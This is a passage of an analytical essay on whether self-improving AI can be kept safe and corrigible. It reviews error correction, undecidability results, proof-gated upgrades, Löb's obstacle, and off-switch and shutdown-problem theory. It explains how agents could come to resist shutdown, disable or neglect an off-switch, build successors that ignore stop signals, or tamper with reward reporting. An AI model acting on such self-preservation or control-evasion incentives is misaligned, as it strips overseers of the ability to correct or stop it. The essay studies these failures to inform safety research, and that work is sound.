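Five copies would keep the risk to this one item below 1% for 500 years. For a permanent guarantee, the system could add copies indefinitely so that the failure rate kept falling. A real system would have billions of items to protect, but error-correcting codes use storage far more efficiently than plain voting. The assumption that copies fail independently is more worrying, because a design fault shared by all the memory chips could corrupt every copy at once.

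In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve goals for very long periods. A reader of *The Control Problem* similarly claimed that a well-aligned AI system could design a successor with good enough error-correcting codes to stay uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. Stable goals would remove one way Ellen expects a safe system to become dangerous, but they would not make a system with the wrong goals safe.

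Ellen answered that this reader was attributing a "magical quality" to error correction. Error-correcting codes can restore what a system has stored, but a learning system keeps producing new code, which has no original to compare it with. If a depot tries a reorder level of 12,000 litres instead of 10,000, comparing the setting with a stored copy will show that it has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Reversing every change would prevent the system from learning.

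One way around this is to store a standard instead of a setting. A reader of *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* proposed a central controller, protected by redundant copies, that would keep learning about the world but never change its goals. It would direct other machinery that can adapt. In the coolant example, the controller might store a limit on total production and let each depot choose its own reorder level. It could then check a setting that nobody had tried before against that limit.

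This seems a good answer to the claim that learning must erode a system's goals, but it doesn't settle how to choose the standard. Compliance with a coolant limit is easy to measure, but people need many other things, and Ellen considers words like "survival" too ambiguous to define what a controller should track. A fixed limit might also become unsafe as the world changes. A discharge that a full river can absorb may kill the fish during a drought.

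The same reader imagined a system that would destroy itself on a fixed schedule so that people could build a fresh version. That would limit how long errors could accumulate, but people would need to keep the skills and equipment to rebuild it, and the old factories might pass their own variants to the new machines.

Redundancy also weakens the argument that controllers would need an endless chain of other controllers to check them, since three controllers can check one another. A fault in one then goes unnoticed only if both of the others miss it. If each independently misses one fault in a hundred, both will miss about one in 10,000. But controllers built in the same factories from the same designs might well miss the same faults, and adding a fourth of the same kind wouldn't help catch them.

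### Jets and ploughs

Another critic of Petillo's summary doubted that small errors have to compound. People keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by using backups and by running the systems well below their limits. The critic expected a more intelligent system to do this better.

One defender cited Boeing in reply. The company had tightened its controls after two crashes, but another of its aircraft later lost a door in flight because nobody had put the bolts in. The defender accepted that control usually works but denied that it could work every time. The example fits both views, because the error got through several layers of checks, but the aircraft landed with everyone alive and airlines inspected the rest of the fleet. Nobody could carry out such inspections after an error that killed everyone.

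Petillo thinks that critics who cite reliable engineering have the wrong kind of control in mind. He distinguishes between making a design meet its goal and foreseeing its effects on the wider world. Engineers have mostly stopped jets from crashing, but they have put much less effort into preventing the harm jets do to society or steering the technology to benefit society. Some of these wider effects may then have influenced the engineers' later work, for instance through demand for military aircraft.

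Petillo's more dramatic example is the plough. It produced more food, as its makers wanted, but it also helped bring about dense populations, wealthy elites and large-scale war, which created new demands that drove further inventions. No early farmer could have predicted this. He argues that an AI system that reshaped the world would face the same difficulty, because predicting all the results of its actions would require a model of the whole world, including itself.

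These examples show that meeting a design goal doesn't prevent harm elsewhere. But nobody was trying to control the plough's social effects, so its history is weak evidence about whether someone monitoring those effects could have corrected them.

Refrigeration is a better test. In the 1930s, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because, unlike earlier ones, they were neither flammable nor very poisonous. Chemists didn't realise until the 1970s that these gases could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Nobody foresaw the damage, but people detected it in time to limit it because it was gradual and largely reversible, and they knew which factories made the gases.

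They also had a strong motive, since they needed the ozone layer themselves. Petillo stresses that an AI system would lack this motive because it wouldn't depend on living things to survive. But his argument assumes that the system starts with good goals, which would give it another reason to protect the ozone layer. Its independence from living things would matter only once those goals had weakened, so it doesn't explain why they would weaken.

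### What a controller has to match

Ellen argues that the controller must fall short. Its signals are a tiny fraction of all the physical signals spreading through the environment, so he concludes that most effects must escape it. He adds that the system's hardware can change in ways that its software never represents, so selection can act on effects that the controller cannot predict.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby compared a regulator with its task more precisely in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under his *law of requisite variety*, a regulator can keep an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are twelve disturbances, and no single response leads to the same outcome for any two of them. A regulator with three responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12 / 3 = 4. To allow only one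 outcome, it needs twelve responses.

The law counts only the disturbances that would affect the outcome. So although the world can produce far more disturbances than any machine has responses, that alone does not support Ellen. Countless air molecules strike a person's skin every second, and the body keeps its temperature steady by sweating or shivering in response to their combined effect, without tracking any single molecule. A barrier can reduce the number of disturbances further. Ashby gave the example of a tortoise's shell, which turns a great variety of bites and blows into almost no disturbance to the soft tissue inside.

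A controller protecting people would therefore have to match only the machinery's effects on the air, water, food and temperatures that people depend on, and only closely enough to keep these within a survivable range. It could leave variation in the hardware uncorrected if that variation doesn't affect any of them. So the tiny fraction in Ellen's comparison does not establish the fifth step.

The law doesn't refute the fifth step either. People have many needs, some of them probably still unknown, and a learning system would keep finding new ways to affect them. If harmful disturbances multiplied faster than the controller's responses, control would eventually fail. A controller could slow the growth of disturbances by building everything from a few standard designs, testing each change at one site first, and expanding only as fast as it could monitor the results. Ellen argues that tight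 constraints would stop a system from adapting well enough to sustain itself. A reader who agreed that this trade-off exists asked where it becomes severe enough to matter. Nobody has shown that a system safe enough for people would be too rigid to survive.

Chaotic amplification doesn't rule out control, because we can sometimes control what we can't predict. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit shaped mainly by the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, an example of Petillo's three-body problem. Left alone, it would drift away as small errors grew. Its operators prevent this by measuring the drift and firing its thrusters every few weeks. This works because they can detect an error while it is still small and know which push will correct it. An AI system might be unable to do either for an ecosystem, but the obstacle would then be its ignorance of that ecosystem, which research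 could reduce.

### Perpetual motion and perpetual control

In *Designing for perpetual control* (October 2025), Ellen compares safe self-sufficient AI to a perpetual motion machine. He imagines a machine that keeps learning, and so keeps changing itself, for as long as it runs. He asks whether it would eventually leave the paths that are safe for people if those were only a tiny fraction of the paths that keep it running. A motion machine gradually loses its energy to its surroundings, and he thinks a learning machine would gradually lose its tendency to run as its makers intended, even though it would keep running.

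We can't infer how likely the machine is to follow a safe path from the fraction of paths that are safe. Nearly every possible sequence of steering-wheel turns would take a car off the road, but most drivers arrive safely because they don't steer at random. Ellen replies that evolutionary dynamics would defeat any built-in steering, but this restates the fifth step.

Error correction also differs from perpetual motion because no known law forbids a machine with a power supply from correcting its errors, whereas a machine that did work forever without fuel would violate the conservation of energy. A refrigerator stays cold in a warm kitchen for as long as it has electricity and someone repairs it. Error correction likewise uses energy to keep information in order, and a self-sufficient system could by definition supply its own energy and repairs.

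Ellen treats a learning machine that runs forever as an idealisation, and writes that the control problem looks more like perpetual control the longer the period we consider. That seems right, but it makes the comparison less informative about 500 years than about eternity. He asks other researchers to check any derivation of an inequality that no control method could overcome, though the essay doesn't contain one. If the logic and premises of such a derivation hold up, he thinks funding should move from control research to stopping development.

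One reader remarked that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic should apply to us. If disaster were guaranteed just because perfect control over an endless future is impossible, people would be bound to destroy themselves even without AI. Petillo answers that people's dependence on the living world pulls them back from destroying it. But if so, control doesn't have to be perfect to prevent disaster, as long as something keeps pulling the system back.

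## Can it be proved in advance that a self-modifying system will stay safe?

Ellen has not published a proof that control must fail, but computer scientists proved long ago that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. Several researchers argue that whether an AI system is safe is one of those questions. If they are right, it would be harder to guarantee safety for 500 years, because testing can't establish such low failure rates and proof is the obvious alternative.

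### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. This question is known as the *halting problem*. Suppose someone had a checker that could answer it. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can be right about every program.

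In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost anything a program might do. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever open a certain valve. To find out whether some program T finishes, we could write a new program that first runs T, with no access to the valve, and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if T finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar argument works for any feature of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not for features of the code itself, such as its length, which a checker can read directly.

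In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider harm to humans instead of the valve. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. They conclude that no strategy can do this, because such a machine could run any program. But their definition is so strict that a strategy that stopped every harmful action would not count as containment if it also stopped a few harmless ones.

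Roman Yampolskiy, who has compiled many such results with Mario Brcic, also has a more practical argument, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract from a podcast interview. Like Ellen, he compares permanent control to perpetual motion. He argues that the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. In his view, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) can approach certainty but never reach it, and a self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside what the proof covers.

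The point about stored code is good, because a proof about a program doesn't cover code that the program fetches later. Requiring no bugs at all is too strong, because most bugs in a cooling plant's software would not poison a river, and a proof could be limited to the ones that might.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a test that correctly classifies every program as safe or harmful. However, a developer can manage with a test that approves some useful programs and never approves a harmful one. Such a test could approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. It would reject some safe programs, but the developer could rewrite those in a form that is easier to check.

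Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using *busy beavers*, the very simple programs that write the most symbols before they stop. Researchers group these programs by their number of internal states. When they wrote their paper, there were still about 40 five-state programs that nobody could prove would run for ever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the five-state case. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts. Of those that do, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result.

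So the general question can be undecidable even if people can answer it for every program they care about. The example also shows how hard this can be, since it produced the first new value of its kind in over 40 years and involved programs far simpler than any AI system. But engineers can design a system to make the proof manageable, whereas nobody wrote the five-state programs to be understood.

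Alfonseca and colleagues reject this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think it is useless for a machine that can run any program and takes in the state of the world. This goes too far, because the operating-system kernel seL4 can run any program that fits on the computer, yet its developers have proved that one program cannot overwrite another's memory without permission. They did this without predicting what the programs would do, because the proof only had to cover the kernel, which every program must go through.

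### A gate for upgrades

Self-improvement complicates testing because whoever or whatever writes an upgrade may know how the test works. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed upgrade. They prove that no gate can judge all possible upgrades correctly, accepting every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs an upgrade that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

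Moser and colleagues also consider some ways around the result. A gate that flips coins can't keep its error rate below one third on every upgrade, because a program could try every sequence of flips and turn it into a gate without coins, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome upgrade harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. The theorem applies only to programs that always return an answer, so it doesn't cover human reviewers.

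A gate can decide reliably if it tests a fixed number of upgrades and runs each for a fixed time. The self-referring upgrade then fails, because running the gate takes longer than the time limit. But the gate's decisions are reliable only about what happens within that limit. For example, a system might start out solving ten tasks, all slowly, and each upgrade might speed up one task but make the system stop solving another.

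| Upgrades accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every upgrade is an improvement by the gate's measure, but the system ends up able to do half of what it could do before. This happens without any attempt to deceive the gate. Testing with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend doing so occasionally. For physical side effects, the limit might have to be very long. A one-year test of refrigerants, for example, would have missed the damage to the ozone layer.

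The paper is a preprint that names no journal or conference, so there is no sign of peer review. But its three main theorems also have a version written for a proof assistant, which protects against errors of logic better than most reviewers could. The formal version doesn't establish how well the paper's model fits real AI systems.

### Will safety survive the next change?

Another preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), examines whether a system known to be safe today will still be safe after it modifies itself. It represents self-modification as a fixed, computable rule that turns each program into its successor. The successor's behaviour depends only on how the old program behaved, not on how its code was written. The paper also assumes that a program that never produces any output is unsafe and stays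 unsafe, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these assumptions, it proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

He then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether a system's successor will be safe, even when we know the system is safe now. This doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer to every input, and the rule deletes all its answers except the one for input zero. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so if we know the present program is safe, we also know the next one won't be. The original theorem still holds here, but only because we can't always tell whether the present program is safe.

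The stronger conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose "safe" means closing a valve when an alarm sounds, and a rule requires the successor to finish whatever the old program would have done on receiving a second signal before closing the valve. If that computation never ends, the valve stays open, and no method can predict in every case whether it will end. The prediction would be easy if the rule never changed the code for the valve or anything that code depends on, so a designer has a strong reason to restrict the permitted changes. Gumbau Mezquita recognises this remedy but regards the lost generality as a serious drawback, since he thinks a system restricted in this way is no longer a general intelligence.

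Like Ellen, he expects an endless chain of controllers, because he thinks a supervisor able to check a general AI system must itself be a general AI system. That holds if the supervisor must work out for itself everything the system might do, but not if it only has to check proofs. A small, unchanging program can check a proof that only a very capable system could have found, just as checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving it.

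His result about testing is sounder. If a checker looks only at a finite set of responses, some program will behave perfectly on all of them and badly elsewhere. A checker that reads the program's code might still detect the bad behavior.

Like the work of Moser and colleagues, this is a preprint with no journal listed. The result limits what an algorithm can certify in advance, but Gumbau Mezquita writes that it "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe".

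### Machines that prove before they change

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a self-improving system that changes its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its goal, and searches for proofs while it does its ordinary work. It can even rewrite the part that searches for proofs, on the same condition.

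The Gödel machine never makes a change that lowers its expected utility, provided its axioms are true and its proof system is sound. But Moser and colleagues show that any such machine must miss infinitely many real improvements, because its proof system cannot prove that they are improvements.

The same rule protects the machine's goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one. A badly chosen goal would therefore get the same protection as a good one, and proving that a change is useful would show that it is safe only if the goal takes account of harm.

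The axioms about the physical world are the weakest part. The machine might prove that a new pumping schedule saves energy, but the proof would hold only if the axioms correctly describe how real pumps wear out. If the axioms leave out fish, the machine can't prove that the warm water kills them. Ellen worries mainly about physical effects that the controller doesn't represent, and the Gödel machine has no special way of finding those.

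Another approach is to use measurements instead of proofs. The statistical Gödel machine in *SGM* (2025) accepts a change when test results support it, and limits the chance of ever accepting one that brings no improvement. This reduces the need for true axioms about everything. But *SGM* acknowledges that careful statistics cannot correct a wrong objective, contaminated test data or a change in whatever does the evaluating.

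### Building from verified parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system and propose building only systems that people can verify. Designers would start with a small set of proven operations and combine them in ways that preserve the property they want. For example, a network that recognises cats might output a confidence of 1.3, which is not a valid probability. If the designers add a final step that limits the output to between 0 and 1, the whole system can never output such a number, whatever the network has learned.

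The same idea works for more complicated requirements. A separate program, the *judge*, checks every output and replaces any it rejects with one already known to be acceptable. The main program must always finish, or there may be no output to check. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, because the network has a fixed number of layers. An agent that keeps calling the network might not, so Melo and colleagues add a limit, such as a step counter, that forces the agent into a final state.

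Designers could in principle check every possible input to a system of this kind before switching it on, but this is impractical because an input of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The judge therefore has to operate while the system runs.

Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and the physical world makes this much harder. A judge evaluating a command to open a valve must predict how the water will affect the river. The system also needs a safe output to fall back on. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but for a plant that cools a nuclear reactor, doing nothing might be the worst choice. The step counter has a similar weakness, because it limits how long the agent runs but not how long its effects last.

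For a self-improving system, the judge and the counter must also remain intact after every modification. Gumbau Mezquita objects that verifying one finite system doesn't verify all the systems it could turn into. He is right, but the designers could require every successor to keep the same judge and counter, and check that it does before running it.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports an attempt at something similar in working software. An automated checker examined every case in a simplified model of the software and found that no action could bypass the safety controls. According to the paper, this property still held after six further releases, some of which let the system change itself. The developers also tested deliberately broken models to confirm that the checker could find faults. These are the developers' own claims, but they have published the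 tools so that others can repeat the tests. This kind of property is also easier to prove, because it concerns whether an action went through the controls, not what the action then did to the world.

### Proofs about a model of the world

The *guaranteed safe AI* programme tries to address the physical problem directly. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Omohundro, set it out in 2024. They would require three things before anyone deployed a system. The first is a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a specification of which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which must prove that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least that the chance of a violation stays below some limit.

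People could then examine the world model and the specification without understanding the AI system itself. The world model could also be deliberately cautious. For example, it might allow for any river flow from a severe drought to a flood, and the proof would have to cover the whole range. This deals well with uncertainty about quantities that the modellers thought to include.

A safety proof doesn't cover effects that its model leaves out. The proofs for seL4, an operating system kernel, had this weakness even though they concerned a computer and not an ecosystem. In 2018 researchers revealed that many common processors leak secret data through small differences in timing. The seL4 proofs were mathematically correct, but they did not model those differences.

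Engineers can probably write a good enough world model for a lift or a railway junction. Nobody has written one for a network of mines, refineries and chip plants, together with the air and water around them. One partial solution is to compare the model's predictions with measurements and stop the system when they disagree. Like error correction, this would only catch errors that show up early enough to correct.

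### Can an agent trust its successor?

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. One possible action is to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor is useful for finding actions that the agent hasn't considered. The natural alternative is to prove in general that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe.

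A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 shows that if T can prove, for some statement *S*, that "if T proves *S*, then *S* is true", then T can prove *S* itself. If *S* is "flooding the valley is safe", a T that could prove the agent's general principle could prove that conditional, and so could prove that flooding the valley is safe. The same would be true of every other action. A system that can prove every action safe is useless as a guide, so a useful T cannot prove the principle.

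Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle to self-modifying agents in 2013. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, presents it as a problem with proving that a more powerful successor is reliable, but it arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent, or the same agent a day later. A Gödel machine also faces it when installing code that will keep making changes based on proofs.

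An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a slightly weaker formal system. For example, an agent that uses T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true can trust a successor that uses T. Each generation loses one level of trust, until none is left. This rules out a permanent guarantee, but it matters less over 500 years. A system that modified itself once a day would need about 183,000 levels, and its designers could supply them all at the start. If it modified itself every second, it would use them up in about two days.

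Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions in which trust does not run out, but these have drawbacks. With some kinds of endless trust, each generation can leave an important job to the next because it can prove that the next will do it, and the job never gets done. Another approach uses probabilities instead of certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements under which a reasoner comes to trust its own future judgement. The method is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

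Alternatively, the agent could prove only that its successor can't act without passing the same checker, which doesn't require proving that the checker is always right. People would then have to decide whether to trust the checker, but they would have to decide that about the first system anyway.

### Which agents keep their goals?

These methods would be of little use if the system rewrote its own goal. Omohundro expects a capable system to protect its goal, but *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that whether it does depends on how it evaluates its future. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that discovers it can replace its goal with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

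| Type of agent | How it evaluates a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | Adopts the goal that gives full marks |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, without foreseeing that a changed self would act differently | Sees no difference between changing and staying the same |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how a changed self would act | Makes only harmless changes |

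The hedonistic agent gains the highest possible score by changing its goal, after which it has no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues say that, in the worst case, its only aim would then be to survive so that it keeps receiving that score, though it might equally be indifferent to being switched off. The ignorant agent might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone, for the reason Omohundro gave.

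*Model-based Utility Functions* argued that an agent won't change its goal if it modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues later proved a more reassuring result, that a realistic agent starting with the best possible policy makes no harmful change even if it chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, but real agents often don't. In experiments where agents that learned from their own work became less safe, the agents showed no sign of having decided to abandon a goal. They come closest to the ignorant type. The theorem also protects only the agent's goal, not the information it receives, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

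A realistic agent also resists correction, as Omohundro's argument implies. An agent built to learn what people value might even modify itself to stop learning, because further learning would lead it away from its current goal.

### Adding up the risks

With a fixed, independent risk of 1 in 10,000 per change, the chance of no failure after 10,000 changes is about 37%. A permanent guarantee needs a risk that falls quickly. Say the risk of the *n*th change is 0.01/*n*², so that the first change has a 1% risk, the second 0.25% and the tenth 0.01%. The sum of all these risks is

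0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164

so the chance of ever having a failure stays below 1.7%. It isn't enough for the risk merely to keep falling. With a risk of 0.01/*n*, the sum grows without limit, although very slowly. The table gives the chance of at least one failure.

| Risk of the *n*th change | After 100 changes | After 10,000 changes | After 500 years of daily changes | For ever |
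|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.01/*n* | 5% | 9% | 12% | 100% |
| 0.01/*n*² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

None of these would stay under a 1% ceiling over 500 years. A risk that starts at 0.6% instead of 1% and falls in proportion to 1/*n*² would, because its total is just under 1%.

A permanent guarantee is mathematically possible, but only if those falling risks can be achieved. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that achieving them would stop the system from improving. It sets two conditions for a gate. The chances of accepting a harmful change must add up to a finite total, and the chances of accepting a good change must add up to infinity, so that the system never stops improving. The paper claims that no gate can meet both conditions under risk schedules such as 0.01/*n*², a class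 that it says includes every practical way of budgeting risk.

For example, suppose that no test result is more than 1,000 times as likely to come from a good change as from a harmful one. A gate that accepts a harmful *n*th change with probability at most 0.01/*n*² can then accept a good one with probability at most 10/*n*², which is 0.1% for the hundredth change. Even if every proposed change were good, the gate would accept at most about six of them on average, however long it ran.

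According to *SGM*, controlling the lifetime risk brings improvement to a halt if the gate judges each change on fresh evidence whose strength has a fixed upper limit. If the evidence can get stronger over time, or the gate can properly reuse what it learned from earlier changes, the system may be able to keep improving.

Gathering stronger evidence by testing alone would soon become impractical. To show with 95% confidence that the *n*th change has a failure rate below 0.01/*n*², testers need about 300*n*² trials without a failure. That means 300 trials for the first change and 300 million for the thousandth. After 500 years of daily changes, a single change would need about ten trillion trials.

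A proof avoids this build-up of risk, because the thousandth change need not be harder to prove safe than the first. The world model could still be wrong, but that risk doesn't grow in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that the model of the river contains a serious mistake, the same mistake is present or absent for every change, so the risk from it stays at 1% however many changes the system makes. This holds only while the river stays within the conditions that the model describes. A system that keeps rebuilding its surroundings could move them outside those conditions, with a new chance of error each time.

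## Can a system be made to accept being switched off?

An agent that protects its goal also protects any mistake in that goal, so its developers can correct the mistake only if they can still switch the agent off or change it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build a capable system that has no reason to stop its developers from doing either.

"Corrigibility" (2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. The system must also preserve their ability to correct it as it modifies itself, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too. This last requirement matters most for a self-improving system, because a system that accepts shutdown could otherwise build a successor that doesn't.

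Soares and colleagues want designers to remove a system's reason to resist shutdown, rather than block particular ways of resisting. If a toaster burns the bread, they say, nobody fixes it by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. A penalty for deception has a similar flaw, because the system still gains by misleading people, so it has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover.

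### Paying a system not to care

To make the problem manageable, Soares and colleagues reduced it to a single shutdown button and set five requirements:

1. The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
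5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest design gives the system a fixed reward for shutting down when told to. Suppose it expects to earn 100 points by working, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If shutdown earns 20 points, the system expects 60, and would give up as much as 40 points to make sure that nobody presses the button. If shutdown earns 200, the system gains from being shut down, and might do harm on purpose to get someone to press it. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only while the system still expects to earn 100 by working.

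*Utility indifference*, a method that Stuart Armstrong proposed, adjusts the reward automatically. Let U_N be the utility function for normal work and U_S the one that rewards a safe shutdown. If nobody presses the button, the system receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensating term that depends on its earlier action *a*:

f(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | pressed, *a*]

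E is the expected value. The first part compensates the system for the work it will miss, and the second cancels the value it expected from the shutdown itself. The system therefore expects the same total value whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not use any resources to change the odds.

The same cancellation makes the system fail the fourth requirement. Suppose the system is about to build heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the stop signal would take one point off the system's score for work. If the machinery ignored the signal, a shutdown would be disastrous, with a score of −1,000 under U_S.

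| | Machinery obeys the signal | Machinery ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, if nobody presses (U_N) | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown, if somebody presses (U_S) | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensating term | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The compensation covers the disaster in full, so the system builds the machinery that ignores the signal and saves its one point. It would make the same choice when rewriting its own code or deciding whether to repair a faulty receiver. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists keeping the switch working through self-modification among the aims of this research, but this formula gives the system no reason to give up even a fraction of a point to do so.

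The formula also gives the system a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose a coin toss will earn the system 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score given "not pressed" rises to 10, and the formula awards the system 10 points in both cases. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but considered the failure with successors harder to fix. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but makes the system act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

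Ordering the system to preserve its off-switch above everything else would not work either, because it might then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that the switch worked. Somebody has to decide how much effort the system should put into preserving the switch.

### A robot that isn't sure

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found a way to make the off switch valuable to the system. Their robot is designed to satisfy the human's preferences but has incomplete information about them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

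Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth +6 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's true value, she will allow it in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The robot therefore gains 3.2 over acting at once by leaving its switch alone, which is the expected harm she prevents (0.4 × 8).

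This robot would sacrifice up to 3.2 points to keep its switch working, while the utility-indifferent system would sacrifice none. For the same reason, it would prefer a successor with a switch, as long as the successor had similar uncertainty and a human could resolve it.

Both conditions can fail. If the robot is certain the action is worth +6, acting and deferring both give 6, and the incentive to defer disappears. If it also knows that the human sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch. The next table keeps the values +6 and −8 but varies the robot's confidence. The last column assumes the human is equally likely to make a mistake whether the action is worth +6 or −8.

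| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 90% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 13% |
| 99% | 5.86 | 5.94 | 1.3% |
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 0% |

Sometimes a system is right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch. A system is dangerous when it is confident and wrong. Designers can't avoid this just by making the system as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

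The original calculations assumed particular patterns of belief and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed those assumptions and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Self-improvement can weaken both conditions. The system becomes more confident as it learns, and as it becomes more capable, human decisions may look more like the toddler's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, the human is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

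Soares and colleagues had a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by expressing their own dissatisfaction. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and learn from the evidence, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. It is uncertain about the facts it was built to learn, but not about whether the programmers told it to learn the right thing.

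### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets a weaker requirement than corrigibility. The agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why even this is hard.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone will press it, or make it more likely. Suppose the agent expects to discover ten facts if it keeps running and two if it shuts down. If it leaves the button alone, it has a 50% chance of being shut down and will discover six facts on average. If interfering lowers that chance to 10%, the average rises to 9.2. By the theorem, under conditions that mostly look harmless, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on or of shutting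 down will interfere to bring about the one it prefers.

The second theorem shows why it is difficult to make an agent that has no preference about being shut down. Suppose an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer, and can discover from zero to five in either a short life or a long one. This gives six possible short lives and six long ones, or 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long one. It can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs, and will care about shutdown in at least 30.

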